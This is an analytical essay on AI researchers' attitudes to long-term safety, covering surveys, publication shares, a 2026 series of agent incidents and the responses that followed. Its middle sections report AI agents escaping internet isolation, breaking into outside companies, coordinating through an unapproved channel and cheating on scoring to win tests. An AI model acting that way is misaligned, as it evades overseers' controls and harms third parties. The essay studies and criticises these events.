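Field found that respondents who knew more about AI safety were more concerned, and suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If that is right, teaching researchers the main ideas should make many of them worry. But the relationship was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

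Another of Field's comparisons looks stronger. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 people were in the well-informed group, and it probably included most of the ten or so safety researchers, who strongly rejected the statement. If all ten were in the group and none of them agreed, then four of the remaining 16 did, or 25%. That is still lower than 41%, but with only 16 people, the difference could easily be chance.

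Concern about AI safety could also lead researchers to learn its concepts. Hardly anyone learns about coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, unless they are already interested in AI safety. The fellowship through which Field found most of the safety researchers attracts people who have already decided that the subject matters, and they learn its vocabulary afterwards. Expecting AGI soon could also cause both the concern and the familiarity, since it gives people reason to worry about AI and to read about its safety.

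Only experiments can separate these explanations, and the existing ones are small. Field randomly assigned short texts to respondents and found no measurable effect. About half of the researchers who answered Gates's follow-up reported a lasting change of belief after an interview, but there was no comparison group. The Harvard newcomers' views changed a good deal over the evening, though the change may not have lasted. Before the event, attendees who had read a great deal about the risk gave no higher estimates than those who had read little. This is only weak evidence against the idea that reading creates most of the concern, because newcomers who were not worried probably stayed at home.

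On this evidence, the link between reading about safety and worrying about it probably exists mainly because worried researchers choose to read more. Reading and conversation do seem to persuade some people who are new to the arguments, but two thirds of Field's respondents already knew at least a little about the alignment problem, so few researchers may be completely new to it. A better test would be to randomly assign students to a course on AI safety and ask them a year later about their beliefs and their choice of research topic.

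### What researchers publish

Although researchers may want more safety research, it makes up a small share of AI publications. In a 2024 *Science* article on managing extreme AI risks, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues put the share at 1% to 3%. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, found that it was about 2% for 2017 to 2022. The annual number of safety papers grew by 315% over that period, but AI research as a whole was also growing quickly, so safety's share rose much more slowly. The count ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and the share may well have risen since.

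Two percent is a small share given that 72% of researchers want society to give safety research more priority, but it is a lot of work by the standards of 2013. NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. If 2% of those were about safety, that one conference accepted about 100 safety papers.

How many of these papers concern the long term depends on what counts as safety, a term mainstream researchers had already broadened to include ordinary reliability. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems, such as resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. Conference categories do not separate long-term concerns from such problems either. In 2025 ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, had a single subject area for alignment, fairness,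 safety, privacy and societal considerations. A paper about keeping medical records private and a paper about AI systems that deceive their developers would both belong there. Counting only papers about losing control of very capable systems would give a figure below 2%, possibly far below.

The standing of safety research has changed more clearly than its volume. In 2024 ICML gave one of its best paper awards to an experiment on debate between AI systems. Human judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read, and were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The experiment tests the harder part of scalable oversight, in which the overseer knows less than the machine, though a person who hasn't read a story is only a rough stand-in for one who can't understand a superhuman system. In 2025 ICLR gave an outstanding paper award to research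 showing that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a language model's answers, which makes the training easy to get around.

Students have much weaker career reasons to avoid long-term safety now than they did in 2015, but most researchers still work on something else. Funding may partly explain this. Most of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and researchers who want more safety work may not control the budget for it.

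Paper counts also miss much of the safety research at companies, whose staff often publish it in technical reports and blog posts, or not at all. But companies keep even more of their capabilities research private, so the true share of all AI research that concerns safety could as easily be below 2% as above it.

Most researchers seem content to let others do safety work, but hostility to the subject does not seem to be why the share is low. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The few industry respondents rejected the statement more firmly than the academics did.

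## Summer to December 2026: incidents with AI agents and the response of researchers

Until 2026, people arguing about whether visible failures would persuade AI researchers to worry about long-term safety had few examples, and most of those, such as a photo program's insulting labels, had little to do with losing control of AI. Then in July, OpenAI and later Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had accessed other organisations' computers without authorisation. The incidents were public, involved some of the most advanced AI systems in existence, and hurt nobody, which made them a very good test of Shah's prediction that the field would respond to failures short of catastrophe.

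### What the agents did

In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this, and OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists Modal Labs as another outside company the models broke into.

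Nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company, and they seem to have done it to get a better score on the test. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. In a summary of the findings under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated through a channel that nobody had approved. The agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

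*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described a cleaning robot doing the same thing on a smaller scale, covering up a mess instead of cleaning it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that in her personal view the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei later blamed Anthropic's incidents partly on imperfect filtering of broken training environments. A training environment is a practice task with a way of scoring the result. If a flaw in the task lets a model score well by cheating, training rewards the cheating, and the model may then look for similar flaws elsewhere. The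 Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

These events support one part of Shah's 2019 argument and count against another. He expected systems to fail in small ways before they failed in large ones, and OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. But he also expected researchers to notice the small failures and investigate them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. One case at one company can't show how often his expectation holds, especially since the failures that researchers catch in time rarely make the news.

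### The letter of 28 July

A week after OpenAI's first disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They said society might need the option to slow down, but competition discouraged any one company or country from doing so alone. They wanted the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

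The letter's signatories asked for a brake that governments and companies could use later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) points out that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

All 1,134 people who signed by the end of the first day worked at companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of that day's list in *Pacing the Frontier*, posted online by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, with a few from seven smaller groups at firms such as Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines. The total later passed 1,300.

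The signatories include people who had worried about AI for years, such as Amodei, Olah, Leike and Shah. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, who are in charge of making models more capable, also signed. In 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had publicly rejected the premise of the pause letter. The change at Meta is partly due to new staff rather than people changing their minds.

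Only one of the 70 signatories who left public comments, a data engineer at Meta, mentioned the Hugging Face incident by name, although the timing suggests that it prompted people to sign. Many more wrote about the speed of progress, the automation of AI research, or competition. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that progress had repeatedly surprised her over a decade, even though she kept updating her predictions.

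On this evidence, expecting advanced AI soon did more to produce the letter than seeing a system misbehave. That fits the watershed theory of 2013, that researchers become worried once they agree advanced AI is near, better than the idea that failures persuade them. The comments are an imperfect guide, because the letter was about automated research and people naturally wrote about that. Someone whom the incident had finally persuaded to sign might not have mentioned it.

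A few signatories also gave a reason close to Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at rival companies and in rival countries could see that the others wanted to slow down. Yudkowsky had expected AI researchers to keep waiting for one another. The letter suggests that they can create their own signal, as Google's employees did in 2018, although this one took a decade of rapid progress and a request mild enough for their employers to endorse.

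### What a signature shows

The signatories were a small minority of the staff at their companies. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a calculation that divides the number of signatories on the evening of 28 July by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
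| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These headcounts include non-technical staff, so the share of researchers who signed can't be calculated from them. That share was probably higher than the table suggests, because most signatories who gave a job title had a technical one, although the list also includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. The Google DeepMind figure is the least reliable, because its denominator seems to leave out most of Google, while the signatories include people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business.

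People who did not sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter, or thought it too weak. Nearly a quarter of the signatories on the first day withheld their names, so some others may have wanted to sign but worried about the consequences. But employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who signed were supporting a position their company endorsed, so signing was less risky for them than most public stands are.

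Signing the letter is also weaker evidence of long-term concern than its tone suggests. IFP, a Washington think tank, divides the letter into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good response. The employees signed a weaker version of the first claim, that the companies believed they could be close. A signatory could doubt that the companies were right and still want a plan in case they were.

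The signatories expressed widely different views in their comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately slowing AI could do more harm than good if governments handled it badly, but he signed because he preferred a planned slowdown to an improvised one. By contrast, Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making existential risks more likely.

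This is well short of the agreement Shah tried to forecast in 2020. His test required researchers to accept that nobody should build superintelligent AI until someone had solved at least one of the main safety problems. The signatories accepted only that the world should be able to slow down if it wanted to. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter progress but complained that it was still "softpedaling". He thought the letter should have called for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. thezvi agreed with much of this but thought, probably rightly, that asking for a stop would have lost many signatures. The letter gained support by leaving open how bad the danger is, much as the 2015 letter had.

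It also doesn't show what the wider field thinks, because only company employees could sign. AI Impacts invited 19,874 conference authors to its fourth survey. Even if all 1,324 people on the later list were among them, they would be less than 7% of the group. The survey can't show whether the incidents changed researchers' views, because respondents answered it a year and a half earlier. To measure the effect on ordinary researchers, someone would need to ask a similar sample the same questions after July and compare the answers.

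### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

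Amodei had worried about AI risk for at least a decade, but his view of what to do about it had changed. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could now get a lot of evidence from existing models.

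Karnofsky made much the same case for late safety work in 2013, but in his essay Amodei partly concedes Yudkowsky's reply that there might not be enough time. Late safety work may be the most productive kind, but only if companies slow down enough to do it.

He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae objected that letting outsiders watch does not slow development, and that the two steps that would slow it depended on other people. The objection is fair, though companies could hardly trust one another to slow down without some way to check.

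Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit outside evaluators too. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support. Altman added that companies could start without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law, whereas Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

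Most of this apparently sudden consensus was three years old. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Musk had signed the pause letter. Hinton and Bengio published a paper in September with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others, but these four had also expressed concern before. Hinton and Bengio had been warning about extinction since 2023, and Pachocki and Clark had signed the July letter. These statements show that people who were already worried agreed it was time to act. They are much weaker evidence that the incidents had made anyone worried.

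Jacob Coxon, who signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic in September and said the industry was gambling with people's lives. Around the same time, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10%. The median conference author in the fourth AI Impacts survey had given a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment nearly two years earlier, but Infobae treated Hubinger's estimate as a startling admission. The main difference from the survey respondents was that Hubinger worked at a company whose products people used every day.

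### Whether the companies fixed the cause

According to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The pause on GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest model, lasted a little over two weeks, after which OpenAI released the model to a limited set of users. That may be enough time to improve security around a model, but it seems very little time to understand why the model behaved as it did.

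OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out a four-part plan to strengthen the security of the company's research systems, monitor more closely the reasoning that models write before they act, improve alignment during training, and reorganise its incident response. Only the alignment work addresses why the agents cheated. The other measures should make it harder for misbehaving agents to do damage, or easier for staff to catch them.

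That balance is reasonable in the short term, since a company shouldn't wait until it fully understands what is wrong with a system before securing it. But if the security improvements work well enough, they could remove the pressure to do the slower research. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to log such incidents and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers. It wanted to know what "motives" had driven the behaviour and how training had produced them. Six days on OpenAI's premises were a start, but probably nowhere near enough to answer those questions.

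On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published the plan, an agent in one of its training runs got past restrictions on internet access. The company stopped the run and announced a wider pause in work on its most capable models. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. The 20 September incident suggests that the August repairs had not removed the cause. But OpenAI was now noticing such behaviour sooner and shelving a release because of it, which is closer to what Shah had predicted than its conduct in May and June was.

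Anthropic's measures did somewhat more to address the cause. At the end of August it said that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) traced his interest in the risks back to *Concrete Problems* and argued that the size of those risks depends on the choices of the people who build AI. He also announced that Anthropic had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

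According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, many of them from the teams that train its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It was also revising its training environments and data to improve alignment. If faulty environments taught the models to cheat, this is the right place to look for a fix, although nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the changes worked.

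Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after finishing a leading model before using it to make the next one more capable, which would give human researchers time to study the new model. Amodei wanted the law to require every company to wait more than four times as long, initially 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he called the voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, and said the delay was not a response to any incident.

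Anthropic was now delaying a model without having promised to, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The delay supports Anthropic's claim that it would still act carefully without the pledge. But a company can drop an experiment even more easily than a pledge, and the delay affected future models, not current sales. Anthropic released two new leading models in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

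Some of the people most worried about AI thought all this was too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an international agreement because the United States did not have that large a lead over China. Lifland wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible to help bring about such an agreement. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the assumption that careful work and moderate caution would be enough. Six weeks and 100 extra people are a serious contribution if alignment is mainly a matter of competent engineering, but not if researchers do not yet know how to align superhuman systems at all.

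### An ordinary security failure

Many people attributed the same incidents to bad management. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, focuses on gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance and on warnings the company missed. On this view, the lesson is to run tests properly, because OpenAI gave software that was good at breaking into computers a reason to do so, switched off some of its safeguards, and did not watch it closely enough.

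There is a good deal of evidence for this reading. OpenAI reported that its product safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the breach, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, and had been fairly cautious about it. A reader of Cotra's post suggested a similarly simple explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and that communicating in secret or influencing the scorer helped them do it.

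But the explanation that the agents were only trying to get a high score is nearly the same as Russell's original worry. It answers people who think the agents acted out of malice toward Hugging Face, but does little to answer Russell, whose worry was never about malice. OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

The two sides can agree on what happened and still disagree about what it means for more capable systems. If better security can always contain agents like these, the main lesson of the incident is that companies need to configure their tests more carefully. But the same behaviour will become much more dangerous if agents get better at getting past controls faster than companies improve them. The July incident provides little evidence about which will happen, because OpenAI's controls were weaker than they could have been.

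How surprising the behaviour was also matters. Most respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey already expected some leading AI systems in 2043 to find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. A researcher who held that view learned from the incident only that this was happening about 17 years early. The number of incidents should not change such a researcher's view much either. If several companies trained their models with similar methods on similarly flawed tasks, their failures share a cause and are not independent evidence.

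### Doubts about general intelligence

Other researchers can take the incidents seriously and still reject the long-term worry, because they do not think current methods lead to general intelligence. In September 2026, LeCun was still calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Agents' ability to break into computers does not refute him, because they can check for themselves whether an attack has worked, try many approaches and keep the successful ones. Success at such tasks may be weak evidence of ability at work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

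This position is coherent but less reassuring than it was in 2023. LeCun's comparison with a turbojet that nobody had invented yet fits less well now, because the agents of 2026 existed, whatever they lacked, and researchers could study how they went wrong. The agent takeover of the internet that Amodei fears would not require a machine that can do everything a person can. The people who signed the July letter were worried about the automation of AI research, much of which consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. To dismiss their worry, a sceptic has to argue that AI research needs abilities that current methods cannot produce.

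### Suspicion of commercial motives

Amodei's September essay appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry and not a machine learning researcher, agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial pressure could produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. The company was telling investors that it could compete for $30 trillion in potential revenue. Karpf concluded that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. David Sacks, a technology investor, also questioned Amodei's motives. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, some readers saw the essay as a marketing ploy, while others saw it as a proposal that did not go nearly far enough.

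A leading company stands to gain from rules that hold everyone at the current pace, and Anthropic's policy on open models invites the same suspicion of self-interest. Over the summer it did not sign a letter defending models that anyone can download. It then published its own position, in which Amodei called for a crackdown on rivals that copy a model's abilities on an industrial scale, as Willison (2026) reported. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open models.

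The details of Amodei's November proposals fit the charge less well. Ng had complained in 2023 that large companies wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors, but Amodei's rules would apply only to the companies with the most advanced models. He also proposed measures that a company seeking only protection would probably not have requested: states could pass stricter laws, regulators could block a model's training or release, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they follow the rules.

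Commercial motives also don't explain well why Coxon resigned or why some signatories criticised their own employers. They could still affect which worries a company publicises and how much it gives up to address them. So far, caution seems to have had little financial cost. Anthropic went public in November, and its share price rose by 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay.
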